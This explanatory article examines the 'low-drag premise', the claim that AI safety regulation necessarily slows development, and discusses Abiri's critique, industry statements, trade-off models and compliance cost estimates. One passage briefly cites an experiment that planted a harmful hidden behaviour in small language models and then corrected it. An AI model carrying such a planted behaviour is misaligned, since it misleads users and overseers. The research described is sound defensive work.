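# The low-drag premise: does safety regulation have to slow AI development?

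## The claim that safety rules must slow AI down

The low-drag premise is the claim that safety regulation necessarily imposes crippling costs on the development of artificial intelligence (AI), so a country or company must give up safety to keep its speed. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri named the claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) and argued that it is false. The dispute is part of a wider debate about how far governments should regulate AI while the United States and China compete to build the most capable systems. Opponents of regulation fear that rules would let a rival take the lead. Many supporters reply that good rules cause little delay or even save time, and a smaller group favours certain rules because they would slow the technology down.

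In this dispute, safety regulation means law that makes AI developers reduce the harm their systems could do. Disclosure rules require developers to publish or report information, such as safety test results. Mandatory testing requires them to look for dangerous behaviour, often by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Licensing bars a developer from training or releasing a system until a regulator approves it. Liability rules make a developer pay for harm its system has caused, but let it choose its own precautions. Governments combine these measures. Abiri recounts that in 2023 Chinese regulators dropped blanket licensing from their draft rules on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) but still required security assessments and the filing of algorithms with the state.

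### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri criticizes a doctrine he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, which holds that states should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. On this view, every extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk that near-term oversight could address, so a state should delay or weaken regulation until its lead is out of reach. Earlier critics mostly disputed the idea that AI development is an arms race. Abiri accepts that premise for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would provide the security its advocates promise.

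The doctrine depends on three premises, all of which have to be true:

- **A durable lead.** A burst of deregulated speed produces a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
- **Costly oversight.** Measures such as licensing, red-teaming and disclosure cost enough money or time to matter in the race, so that removing them brings a real gain in speed. This is the low-drag premise.
- **A net gain in security.** Reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

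A critic therefore has to refute only one of these premises. If oversight barely slows development, a state gains little by dropping it, however long a lead would last. A defender has to establish all of them, and showing that oversight slows development substantially doesn't show that leads last (Abiri thinks they last for months) or that speed makes anyone safer.

The name "low-drag premise" is confusing because the premise is that safety rules cause high drag. A rule's drag is how much it slows development, compared with the same world without the rule. The label makes sense only as a description of what deregulators hope for, a country that moves with little drag once the rules are gone. The opposite view, that rules slow development only a little, is closer to Abiri's own, at least for well-designed rules.

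Abiri also states the premise in a weaker and a stronger form, and the difference affects what his evidence can prove. When he lists the three premises, the costs need only be "large enough to matter in the race". Some pages later, the premise is that regulation "necessarily imposes crippling costs". One effective rule that imposes little burden is enough to refute "necessarily", but it doesn't show that the rules legislatures actually pass impose little burden. Abiri concedes that poorly designed regulation can create harmful drag, and gives American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis as an example. The Regulation Sacrifice needs only the weaker form. A government deciding whether to drop a clumsy bill wants to know how much of a burden that bill would impose, and it helps only a little to learn that a better bill would have imposed less. Abiri would answer that the government should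 write the better bill, since he thinks how a state regulates matters far more than whether it does.

### Who asserts the premise

Much of the industry's case dates from early 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, warned that state laws could impose "burdensome compliance requirements" and so weaken American competitiveness and national security. It counted 781 AI-related bills before state legislatures that year and wrote that this patchwork "risks bogging down innovation". Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that policymakers had often ignored "the costs that misguided regulation can have on innovation", and predicted that fragmented rules "would slow the development of AI". In October of that year NetChoice (2025), a trade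 association of internet companies, warned the government against copying Europe's "compliance-driven ossification".

Vice President J.D. Vance had been blunter at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He also said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

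By November 2026 the administration's position was less simple. On 9 November, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* that Donald Trump seemed willing to accept some limits. In a speech to foreign leaders ten days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but promised to block anything that would "control and stifle" it.

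News agencies differ on what else Trump ruled out. In Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, he opposes any form of "robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation" instead, which would mean he was targeting international control, not domestic law. That wording fits Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and Trump's speech to the United Nations that September, in which he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). But both versions of the sentence include the promise to block anything that stifles AI, which is broad enough to cover domestic law too.

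The president opposed rules that might slow American AI, but his administration was using regulation to slow China's. Business Standard noted that, days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had issued a rule to require licences for supplying advanced AI chips to customers in five countries, in order to keep offshore computing power from China.

Few of these people assert the premise in the form Abiri attacks. Google complained of "misguided" regulation and Vance of "excessive" regulation, and Vance also asked for international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it. Abiri reports that OpenAI argued even modest compliance requirements could undermine national security, but OpenAI's submission concerns burdensome requirements in state law. In it, OpenAI also asked for a single federal "front door" through which companies could choose to have their models tested and help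 develop safety standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which assumes that such regulation is possible. Londoño (2026) makes the same assumption in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He expected the incoming Congress to want heavy-handed rules and recommended a light-touch law that would address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

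Google went further in June 2026, when it proposed a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) describes the plan. Industry would pay for the regulator and a federal agency would supervise it. The regulator would set safety standards and oversee audits before companies release their models, but it would also have to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe objects that a regulator must be able to hold a system back when the evidence on it is incomplete, and that this becomes hard to defend once speed is a national priority. When companies that hold the premise help design a regulator, its mandate can therefore still contain a milder form of that premise.

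Abiri's harsher reading still has some support. Someone who opposes only excessive regulation, but finds every actual proposal excessive, holds the strong premise in practice. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. Such a moratorium stops good rules along with bad ones. Its supporters could argue that having fifty different sets of rules is the problem, even if each set is good, and OpenAI and Google both made that complaint. But that is an argument for one national law, and the moratorium would have removed the state laws even if Congress never passed one.

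### How rules are said to do harm

Abiri identifies three routes by which, according to those who hold the premise, safety rules slow a country down.

One argument is that safety rules divert resources from development. The money, staff time and computing power that a developer uses to comply with a rule, known as its compliance cost, can't go toward building models. This includes what it spends on assessments and paperwork. The argument is strongest for start-ups, which depend on investors' money and may run out of it. In Paris, Vance said that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, smaller firms faced endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users.

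The industry also objects to delay. In Abiri's summary of its argument, AI capabilities double every six months, so a product that waits a year for approval is out of date when it arrives, while Chinese competitors release theirs freely. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote in January 2025 that President Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same. Abiri replies that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Delay can also begin before a law is in force. NetChoice told the government that start-ups were putting off their AI plans because they were unsure what the rules would be.

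The last way safety rules are said to slow AI development is by driving talent and capital to places with lighter rules. OpenAI told the British government in April 2025 that investment would go to countries whose regulation encourages AI development, and that talent would gather where companies build and train their models. Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British organisation for start-ups, in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Neither document is good evidence about safety rules, because OpenAI was answering a consultation on copyright, and Tech Nation explained its finding by pointing to shortages of skilled people and of capital for growing companies.

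Compliance costs and approval delays slow a company down wherever it is, but a company that moves abroad may lose no speed at all. In that case, the country it leaves falls behind while AI worldwide advances about as fast as before. This is a serious loss for someone who cares about the national race, but it may matter little to someone concerned with the overall pace of AI.

OpenAI also argued that Chinese developers would benefit from "regulatory arbitrage", because American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. If that is right, even a moderate burden could matter, because it would fall only on American companies.

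### Four claims inside the premise

The premise combines four claims, and different evidence bears on each:

1. Every safety rule costs something.
2. The cost is large.
3. The cost is large however legislators design the rule.
4. A country or company must therefore give up safety for speed.

It is almost trivially true that every rule has a gross cost, since somebody must at least read it and fill in a form. But a rule may have no net cost, because it may also save a developer money or time, for instance by settling a legal question that would otherwise have delayed a project.

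Whether the cost of complying with safety rules is large has to be measured, and the answer depends on what the cost is compared with. An amount that would ruin a start-up may be negligible for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. High spending alone doesn't show that the rules slow a country in a national race. That also requires evidence of how much later its companies' models arrive.

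Abiri works hardest to refute the claim about design, using cases from finance, car emissions and the approval of medicines. Because the claim covers all possible rules, one sound counterexample refutes it. But the counterexample has to be a rule that achieves its safety purpose. A requirement so weak that nobody changes anything to meet it would also cause little delay, but it would not refute the claim.

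Even if the other three claims are all true, the conclusion that safety must yield also requires a judgement that the speed is worth more than preventing the harm. A person can accept that a rule would delay development by months and still want it, either because the harm is grave or because they welcome the delay. A rule that causes little delay is still not worth having if it prevents no harm.

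### Three kinds of speed

"Slowing AI down" can mean at least three things, and a rule may affect one of them and leave the others alone.

Development speed is how fast companies build more capable models. A law restricting the data on which developers may train would directly affect this speed, which is why Google devoted part of its submission to copyright and privacy. Release speed is how soon a finished model reaches users. Baidu, the Chinese search company, held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a security assessment. Abiri takes this case from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Adoption speed is how widely and quickly people and organisations start using AI. Google asked the US government to simplify the accreditation and procurement procedures that federal agencies must complete before they can use a new AI service, even one already on sale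 to everyone else.

The Regulation Sacrifice is mainly about development speed, since its aim is to reach frontier capabilities before a rival does. Testing before release and licensing that applies only to release affect a later stage. The wait for ERNIE Bot's assessment did not itself prevent Baidu's engineers from working on a successor. A late release can still slow development indirectly, through lost revenue or lost experience of how people use the product, but the length of the wait does not measure the size of that effect. Factors other than safety law may also slow development. In its submission, Google named a possible shortage of new energy supply as the "core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term, and said American permitting procedures appeared inadequate to the demand.

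Adoption also matters to the race, because a country gets little economic or military benefit from models that its firms and agencies do not use. OpenAI urged the federal government to adopt AI as fast as the private sector, arguing that China was pursuing ambitious targets for using AI in public administration, security and the military. A country could lead in building models and still trail in using them, and a rule that slightly slowed its laboratories might hurt it less than a procurement system that kept their products out of government.

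## What makes a trade-off between safety and speed real or false

A country has to give up safety for speed only if it can't have more of both. Economists use the term possibility frontier for the set of best combinations, here of safety and development speed, that anyone can reach with the knowledge and resources they have at the time. A company on the frontier can improve one only by giving up some of the other. If a company is below the frontier, it is wasting something and could improve both at once.

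### A small example

In this invented example, a company takes twelve months to get from one model to the next, and its tests find 60 of the 100 serious faults in each model. Its teams keep their results in different formats and often repeat one another's work. One possible law would require the company to keep a shared record of its tests. A stricter law would also require an outside team to repeat the important tests before work on the next model begins.

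| Rule | Months per model | Serious faults found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12 | 60 |
| Shared test records | 11 | 70 |
| Shared records and an outside check | 14 | 90 |

Shared records improve both safety and speed, because the company started below the frontier. Suppose also that no known method would find more than 70 faults in 11 months, or find 90 in less than 14. Then the company would find 20 more faults under the stricter law than under the milder one but take three months longer per model, and better drafting could not avoid that delay.

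The stricter law seems to cause less delay when it is compared with having no rule, since it then adds two months and finds 30 more faults. But part of the law saves time, which offsets some of the delay from the outside check. A government choosing between the two laws should look at the three months that the stricter one adds over the other.

A rule can also slow a company down without making anyone safer. If a law made this company spend a month on a report that nobody used, each model would take 13 months and the tests would still find 60 faults. Evidence that a law slowed a company therefore doesn't establish a trade-off without evidence that the delay improved safety.

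### Moving the frontier

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the same idea to AI developers and distinguishes two ways to make them safer. Better safety techniques push the frontier outward, so the developer gets more safety for the same sacrifice. A larger "safety budget" means the developer accepts a bigger sacrifice. One way to measure that sacrifice is to compare the developer's rate of progress with the rate it would reach if it ignored the risks of its own AI. A safety measure that slows all its work by 20% would turn a twelve-month project into a fifteen-month one.

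Redwood warns that this picture applies poorly when the pressure for safety comes from outsiders with different beliefs, including governments. Lawmakers have to choose safety measures in advance and favour ones inspectors can verify, and companies lobby over the wording. The resulting law may slow a developer more than it needs to for the safety it provides.

Some proposals would use the law to shift the frontier between safety and speed. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model be required to publish a smaller version one to three months later. The smaller version would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Outside researchers would develop safety methods on it, and the laboratory could apply them to the large model. The paper estimates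 that an 8-billion-parameter version would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the budget for training a frontier model. That estimate covers computing and hosting, but not staff time or the security evaluation that the proposal also requires.

The benefit is less certain than the burden. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a harmful hidden behaviour in several models and found a correction for it in one with half a billion parameters. When they transferred the correction to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the rate of the behaviour fell from about 100% to under 5%. All of these models are tiny compared with the most advanced ones. The paper's diagram of the trade-off frontier moving outward shows what Upadhyay and colleagues hope will happen and isn't based on measurements.

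An opposing online essay, *There’s probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, proposes that for almost any AI agent that achieves a goal safely, another achieves more of the goal unsafely. This is plausible, because the best safe design can't beat the best design overall. But the argument doesn't establish how much performance developers would give up for safety, or whether any company is near the frontier. It also concerns what a finished system can do, not how fast a company can build one.

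### "Necessarily" and "largely illusory"

A law like the one on shared records would be enough to show that safety regulation doesn't necessarily slow AI development. Abiri also concludes more broadly that the trade-off is "largely illusory". That is a claim about how common such laws are, so supporting it would take a fair sample of rules, including the failures. Abiri offers a handful of cases, most of them favourable, and these can't show what is typical.

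Defenders of the premise face the same difficulty in reverse. If a licensing law drove half a country's AI start-ups out of business, that would be a strong reason to repeal it, but it would not show that safety rules necessarily do such damage. To show that, defenders would also have to rule out other laws that might have provided the same safety with much less damage.

A rule that barely slows development shows only that the amount of safety it provides is possible without much delay. In the invented example, the company can find 70 faults without slowing down. If the faults that could cause a catastrophe are among the other 30, the company still has to choose between finding them and keeping its speed. So a critic who wants to show that no sacrifice is needed has to say how much safety a country needs, and then show that rules can provide that much without much delay. Abiri doesn't say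 how much is needed.

### Two arguments that the choice is false

In *The Dual Imperative* (2024), Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, describes a debate between "accelerationists", who want technology to advance without restraint, and "doomers", who want a slowdown and exhaustive regulation before release. He calls the choice between halting AI and accelerating it without restraint a false dichotomy, and wants a middle path.

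This is right, but there could still be a trade-off at every point on the path. Carvão himself asks for a "balance" between innovation and regulation, which would be unnecessary if societies could have both in full. He adds that different societies may strike that balance differently.

Carvão gives two reasons to think regulation can help innovation. A catastrophe would cause a public backlash that could deprive people of AI's benefits, so preventing catastrophes protects progress. He also describes a flywheel, in which regulation rewards safer products, people use them more, and the extra use attracts investment that pays for further innovation. Either mechanism could justify a rule that causes some delay, even to someone who cares only about progress. But Carvão supports them mainly by describing what the European, American and Chinese frameworks were meant to do, and he doesn't measure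 whether investment or development rose as a result.

Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, compares the European Union's AI Act with a proposed ten-year US moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. He examines how each would affect existing liability and discrimination law, and concludes that both the Act and the moratorium would fail by their own standards.

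Herbosch thinks the AI Act restricts developers more than existing law requires. Yet a developer who obeys it gains little certainty, because it can still face claims under national liability and discrimination law. The moratorium would have stopped states from passing AI laws but left judge-made law in place. Courts in different states could then have applied old rules to AI in different ways, causing the fragmentation the moratorium's supporters wanted to prevent. People harmed by AI would still have struggled to prove what went wrong. If he is right, both policies are below the frontier, and a better law could improve on either of them in both safety and speed.

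Herbosch's own proposal is what he calls a Pareto principle for AI regulation. He means the 80–20 rule, that a small part of the effort often produces most of the result, rather than the economist's sense of a change that makes nobody worse off. He favours procedural rules, such as duties to document how a system performs and to keep test records, with a few narrow substantive rules. He expects the procedural duties to impose a small burden relative to what they achieve.

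Herbosch openly accepts that regulation can slow innovation, since compliance takes resources from research, liability reduces profits, and substantive requirements can rule out some AI techniques or demand expensive measures such as human oversight. He also draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford to explain how regulation can promote innovation. His preference for procedural over substantive rules makes sense only if substantive rules hinder innovation more, which is a trade-off. In the abstract, he rejects the idea that effective AI regulation "requires a trade-off", but his argument supports the weaker claim that the first and most useful steps impose little burden. A record of tests also doesn't make a model safer by itself. It helps when a court or regulator acts on what it contains, and that action may be expensive.

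### What "well-designed" has to mean

Many critics of the premise say that well-designed regulation doesn't hinder innovation. This claim is empty if "well-designed" just means "didn't hinder innovation", because any regulation that did hinder it would count as badly designed and so couldn't be a counterexample.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, come close to arguing this way. They accept that failed regulation can stifle progress, but attribute such cases to "design flaws in the regulatory frameworks" rather than to any inherent tension. They also treat innovation as synonymous with responsible innovation. By that definition, a rule that stops an irresponsible product stops no innovation, however much it slows a company down. People may reasonably use the word that way, but the definition can't settle whether regulation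 slows development.

The evidence from aviation has a related problem. In 1959 the chance that a flight in the United States or Canada would end in a fatal crash was about 1 in 25,000, and the recent odds in the United States or the European Union are about 1 in 29 million. Flying became far safer as regulation grew stricter, but these figures don't show how quickly aircraft would have improved under lighter rules.

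A useful definition of a well-designed law has to name features that people can check before they know how the law affected innovation. It should include the safety the law is supposed to achieve, because otherwise a law that changes nothing would count as well designed. It should also specify what counts as hindering innovation, whether that is a late release, fewer new companies or slower progress on the models themselves. Finally, it has to allow for the possibility that a well-designed law slows development. If that happens, the law's supporters can't then blame a flaw that the definition didn't list. One could test such a definition by asking people who don't know the outcomes to sort laws into well and badly designed ones, and then comparing the laws' effects.

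Herbosch's distinction is easier to test. A reader can usually tell from a law's text whether it demands records or forbids a technique, so evidence could disprove his claim that procedural rules are less burdensome. The Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed regulation prompts innovation, needs a definition of "well-designed" that readers can apply in the same way.

Opponents of regulation have a similar problem. Vance warned against "excessive" regulation and Google against "misguided" regulation. If these words mean only "harmful to innovation", nobody could disagree with the warnings, and they don't help a legislator judge a particular bill.

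### Slower for whom, and for how long

Some disagreements about drag persist because people are considering different time frames. A start-up that complains about this year's paperwork and a writer who fears a backlash after a disaster can both be right, since one means the next few months and the other the next decade. Looking further ahead doesn't automatically favour regulation. Redwood points out that a developer that can progress faster may choose to spend more on safety, although Redwood expects this effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread to competitors.

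A rule can also affect one company differently from society as a whole. It may ruin a company but hardly slow the industry, because the company's engineers and customers move to a rival. A measure can cost AI companies almost nothing because somebody else pays for it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) deny that making AI development safer has to slow it down, and propose "win-win" policies to show this. Governments would avoid overregulation for now, but spend heavily on expertise, information and flexible legal powers that they could use later. The burden on companies would be negligible, and taxpayers would pay.

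This is a fair way to avoid a trade-off between safety and speed, because the public adds resources that the companies didn't have. However, much of the safety depends on how governments eventually use their new powers, and using them to stop a dangerous model would slow at least one developer. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger regulation might become necessary, so they mainly argue that preparing for it does little to slow development.

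It also matters whether a rule delays a company once or repeatedly. A company that loses three months setting up a compliance office stays three months behind where it would have been. Under the stricter law in the invented example, the company loses two months on every model compared with having no rule, so by the fifth model it is ten months behind. A month of testing before release adds another month with each model if engineers have to wait for the test to finish, but the delays needn't add up if they can start on the next model during the test. A report that a rule "caused a month's delay" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the engineers had to wait.

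### Why companies might leave free gains untaken

An obvious objection to the claim that regulation can improve safety without slowing development is that if shared test records would save a company a month, it would keep them without a law. A company knows its own work better than a legislature does and has every reason to save the time. On this view, companies have already made the safety improvements that don't slow them down, so whatever a law adds must slow them down.

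The reply is based on the assumptions that the company receives the benefits, knows about them, and can act on them by itself. Each assumption can fail, though not every failure supports the critics of the premise in the same way.

Some of the harm from unsafe AI falls on people other than developers and their customers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modeled how fast industries should adopt a transformative technology while society is still learning about its risks. In their model, the pace of adoption is inefficient when companies don't bear all the damage they cause. This explains why a company might refuse a safety measure that would benefit society overall, but not why it would refuse one that also saves it time. Harm to outsiders is therefore a good reason to regulate, but a poor reason to expect that regulation will place no burden on companies.

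Companies that work together can also miss gains that would make all of them better off. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with safety in the simplest version of the model. As an invented example of that version, suppose each unit of safety adds 4 to the revenue, the companies split the revenue equally, and a company that contributes *n* units of safety pays *n*².

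Suppose two companies contribute to one product, and each unit of safety that either adds brings both of them 2. A company's first unit costs it 1, so it is worth adding. Its second would cost another 3, so each company stops at one and earns 3. If both added two units, each would earn 4 and the product would be twice as safe. But a company that added one unit while its partner added two would earn 5, so neither can trust the other to add the second. A law requiring two units from each makes both richer. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment device, and find that well-placed standards can raise both safety and performance.

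In the same model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can reduce safety. Suppose the law requires the specialist to ensure only 1.9 units of safety in the finished product. The general developer can then contribute nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard. The general developer's earnings rise from 3 to 3.8, while safety falls from 2 units to 1.9. This result depends on how the model is built. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a different cost function, adds competition between the specialists, and finds no such effect. In Tsoy's model, the general developer may still invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of its safety work to the firms that use its AI. Minimum standards raise safety, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

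*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) similarly finds that when the general model starts out weak, requiring a certain level of openness can leave both companies better off than bargaining without the rule. These results cover safety, performance and revenue in simplified markets. They don't measure development time, and Tsoy expressly leaves out catastrophic risks.

A company may also miss a gain because it doesn't know the gain exists. Winter and Bullock note that AI systems may have capabilities that even their creators are initially unaware of, and a developer can't account for a danger it hasn't found. This answers the free-gains objection, since a company can lose time as well as safety through ignorance. But legislators are unlikely to know more than engineers about how to run a test, so missing information is a better reason to make companies look for problems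 and share what they find than to prescribe a technique.

Competition is the hardest case to classify. It can encourage safety when the companies that buy AI suffer from the AI's mistakes, and the competing specialists in Tsoy's model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But a race to be first can discourage it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which resources spent on moving faster can't go to safety. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of them work, the model also assumes that companies see enormous value in being first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. A company in that position may skip precautions it would take if its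 rivals took them too.

A rule that bound every competitor could make them all safer without changing who is ahead. If the precautions take time, the rule would still delay the technology, but a company that cares only about its place in the race would lose nothing. If the rule binds only one country's companies, they can also fall behind competitors elsewhere.

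## Compliance spending and who bears it

The cost of complying with a rule usually has a fixed part and a variable part. A company pays the fixed part as soon as the rule applies to it, however much business it does, because somebody has to read the law, write procedures and set up records. The variable part grows with activity, such as the number of AI systems the company has to test. For a company with *n* systems,

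total cost = *F* + *v* × *n*

where *F* is the fixed cost and *v* is the cost of each system. The average cost per system is *F*/*n* + *v*, which falls as the company grows, because it spreads the fixed cost over more systems.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated both parts for the draft of the European Union's AI Act. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. A company without a quality management system (written procedures for designing and checking its products) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and another €71,400 a year to maintain it. Meeting the Act's technical requirements would cost about €29,000 a year for each system. The table applies the upper figures to three invented companies in their first year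 under the law.

| Company | High-risk systems | Annual budget | First-year cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 1 | €1 million | €431,000 | 43% |
| Medium-sized firm | 10 | €20 million | €694,000 | 3.5% |
| Frontier developer | 100 | €10 billion | €3.3 million | 0.03% |

A frontier developer would need a more elaborate quality system than a start-up. But even if its system cost a hundred times as much, the developer would spend less than 0.5% of its budget on compliance. The start-up's burden falls to about 10% in later years, and it would be much lower from the beginning if the company already had a quality system for other reasons.

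Fixed and variable costs also discourage different things. A fixed cost may deter a founder from starting a company, but once paid, it gives the company no reason to build fewer systems. A variable cost makes each additional system less attractive, even to a large company. A rule with a high fixed cost can therefore drive out many start-ups without slowing the frontier developers, at least until one of those start-ups would have become a frontier developer itself.

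### The estimate of 1–2%

People who think safety rules are cheap to follow usually compare the cost of testing a model with the cost of training it. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests costs about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. She concluded that testing was too cheap to slow innovation.

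A year later, in November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander made a more cautious estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He was considering laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and report dangerous incidents. His calculation has four steps:

1. **Testing.** METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofit organisations, already test AI models for dangerous abilities. Alexander estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he assumed that a developer would need $25 million to do the same work.
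2. **Training.** He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, which it had not yet released. Testing would then add at most a thousandth to the cost.
3. **Staff, complexity and delay.** People who worked in AI laboratories told him that these would make up most of the cost. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of the cost of training.
4. **Later rules.** Alexander expected safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and for a way to verify where advanced chips are. He allowed "maybe another 1%" for these.

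Alexander's first step overstates the cost of regulation, because it counts the entire budgets of two organisations as one developer's expense. His second step may understate it. If a training run costs $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same tests come to 1% of the cost, and multiplying by ten for staff and delay gives 10%. Alexander considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, but argues that American decisions about selling chips to China would still matter far more to the race.

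The estimate depends mostly on the third step, because nine-tenths of the first 1% is based on what a few unnamed people told him. He doesn't say how they divided it between staff, complexity and delay. Delay is also awkward to measure as a share of a training budget, because a developer with billions of dollars can easily hire more testers but can't recover a week its researchers spent waiting for an answer. So the estimate is fairly good evidence that frontier developers can afford the tests, but much weaker evidence about how much time they would lose.

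The estimate may also be too high, because only the costs a law adds should count, and developers would do some of the testing anyway. The writer Rohit Krishnan, who disputes Alexander's conclusion, points out that the major laboratories already spend enormous sums on evaluating and monitoring their models.

### Friction inside a company

Krishnan's main objection, in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, is that a company can't separate compliance from the rest of its work. Compliance staff slow everybody else down by asking researchers for information, calling meetings and holding up decisions. He gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of roughly 80,000 employees work in the legal department. He thinks they put a far greater strain on the business than their 2.5% share of the staff suggests.

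Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and hires ten people to handle compliance, which adds about 1% to its staff. If every researcher then spends two hours of a 40-hour week answering the compliance staff's questions, the laboratory loses 5% of its research time. The compliance budget would not include this loss, because the laboratory would still record the researchers' salaries as research spending.

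Krishnan is right that the burden can exceed direct spending. But his example doesn't show how large the burden is, since he doesn't measure the strain on Facebook. A legal department also negotiates contracts and fights lawsuits, so much of its work has little to do with regulation. And Facebook chose to hire these lawyers, presumably because it thinks they prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown, as Krishnan says.

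He also worries that compliance work would deter the talented young researchers whom laboratories compete to hire. A reader with many friends in the field replied below the post that most strong researchers he knew wanted companies to develop AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. Both men are relying on their impressions. His other worry is that regulation tends to grow, as it did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 2001 attacks. Alexander's second 1% is meant to allow for this, but it covers only the next set of proposals.

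The two writers disagree less than the title of Krishnan's post suggests. Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's individual points and thinks most of the rules then under discussion would not yet do serious damage to American AI. He objects mainly to Alexander's confidence that the overhead is measurable and small.

A budget also leaves out experiments that nobody tries because of a rule. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives an example from nuclear power. American engineers were studying dozens of reactor types in the 1950s, but by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission had begun to accept only applications based on "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, although even at the time experts didn't consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. This is a serious warning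 about rules that favour particular designs. It applies much less to a law that requires developers to publish their safety policies, because they can still build what they like.

Better data could settle much of the argument between Alexander and Krishnan. A developer could record how many hours its researchers spend on compliance, including those outside the compliance team. It could also compare how quickly teams run experiments before and after a law takes effect, using teams the law doesn't affect as a control. If the affected teams slowed by 1% or less, Alexander's figure for the first set of rules would look about right. If they slowed by 5% or 10% while direct spending stayed near 1%, Krishnan would be right that friction is the larger burden. Developers also test voluntarily, so the comparison would have to separate work the law caused from work already under way.

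Industry's compliance figures for 2026 don't separate the testing of frontier models from other compliance work, or show how much research time companies lost. In March the trade association DIGITALEUROPE put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Its members also reported that their cost of complying with all regulation had risen 13% in six years. The €3.3 billion may not be a new measurement, because it equals the top of the range that Renda and colleagues forecast in 2021 for the global AI industry.

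### What the EU AI Act was expected to cost

Renda and colleagues began with an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements, estimated the time each task would take, and checked the results with experts and companies. Making a system robust and accurate was the most expensive requirement, at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764. Together the five came to €29,277, about 17% of the development cost.

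That figure assumes a company does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues reduced the cost by about 36% for 2025 to account for what companies would do without the law and what they would learn with practice. They also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, and estimated a total of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for the global industry in 2025. They left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which could matter a great deal to a small firm with no lawyers of its own.

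When the Commission proposed the law, it used a lower estimate, expecting suppliers to pay about €6,000 to €7,000 for each high-risk system, or 4–5% of the cost of development. It left out human oversight and accuracy because it reasoned that oversight is mostly the customer's expense and that suppliers have to make their products accurate anyway. This is a fair account of what suppliers pay, but customers who face higher running costs may buy fewer systems, so leaving out oversight understates the cost of the law.

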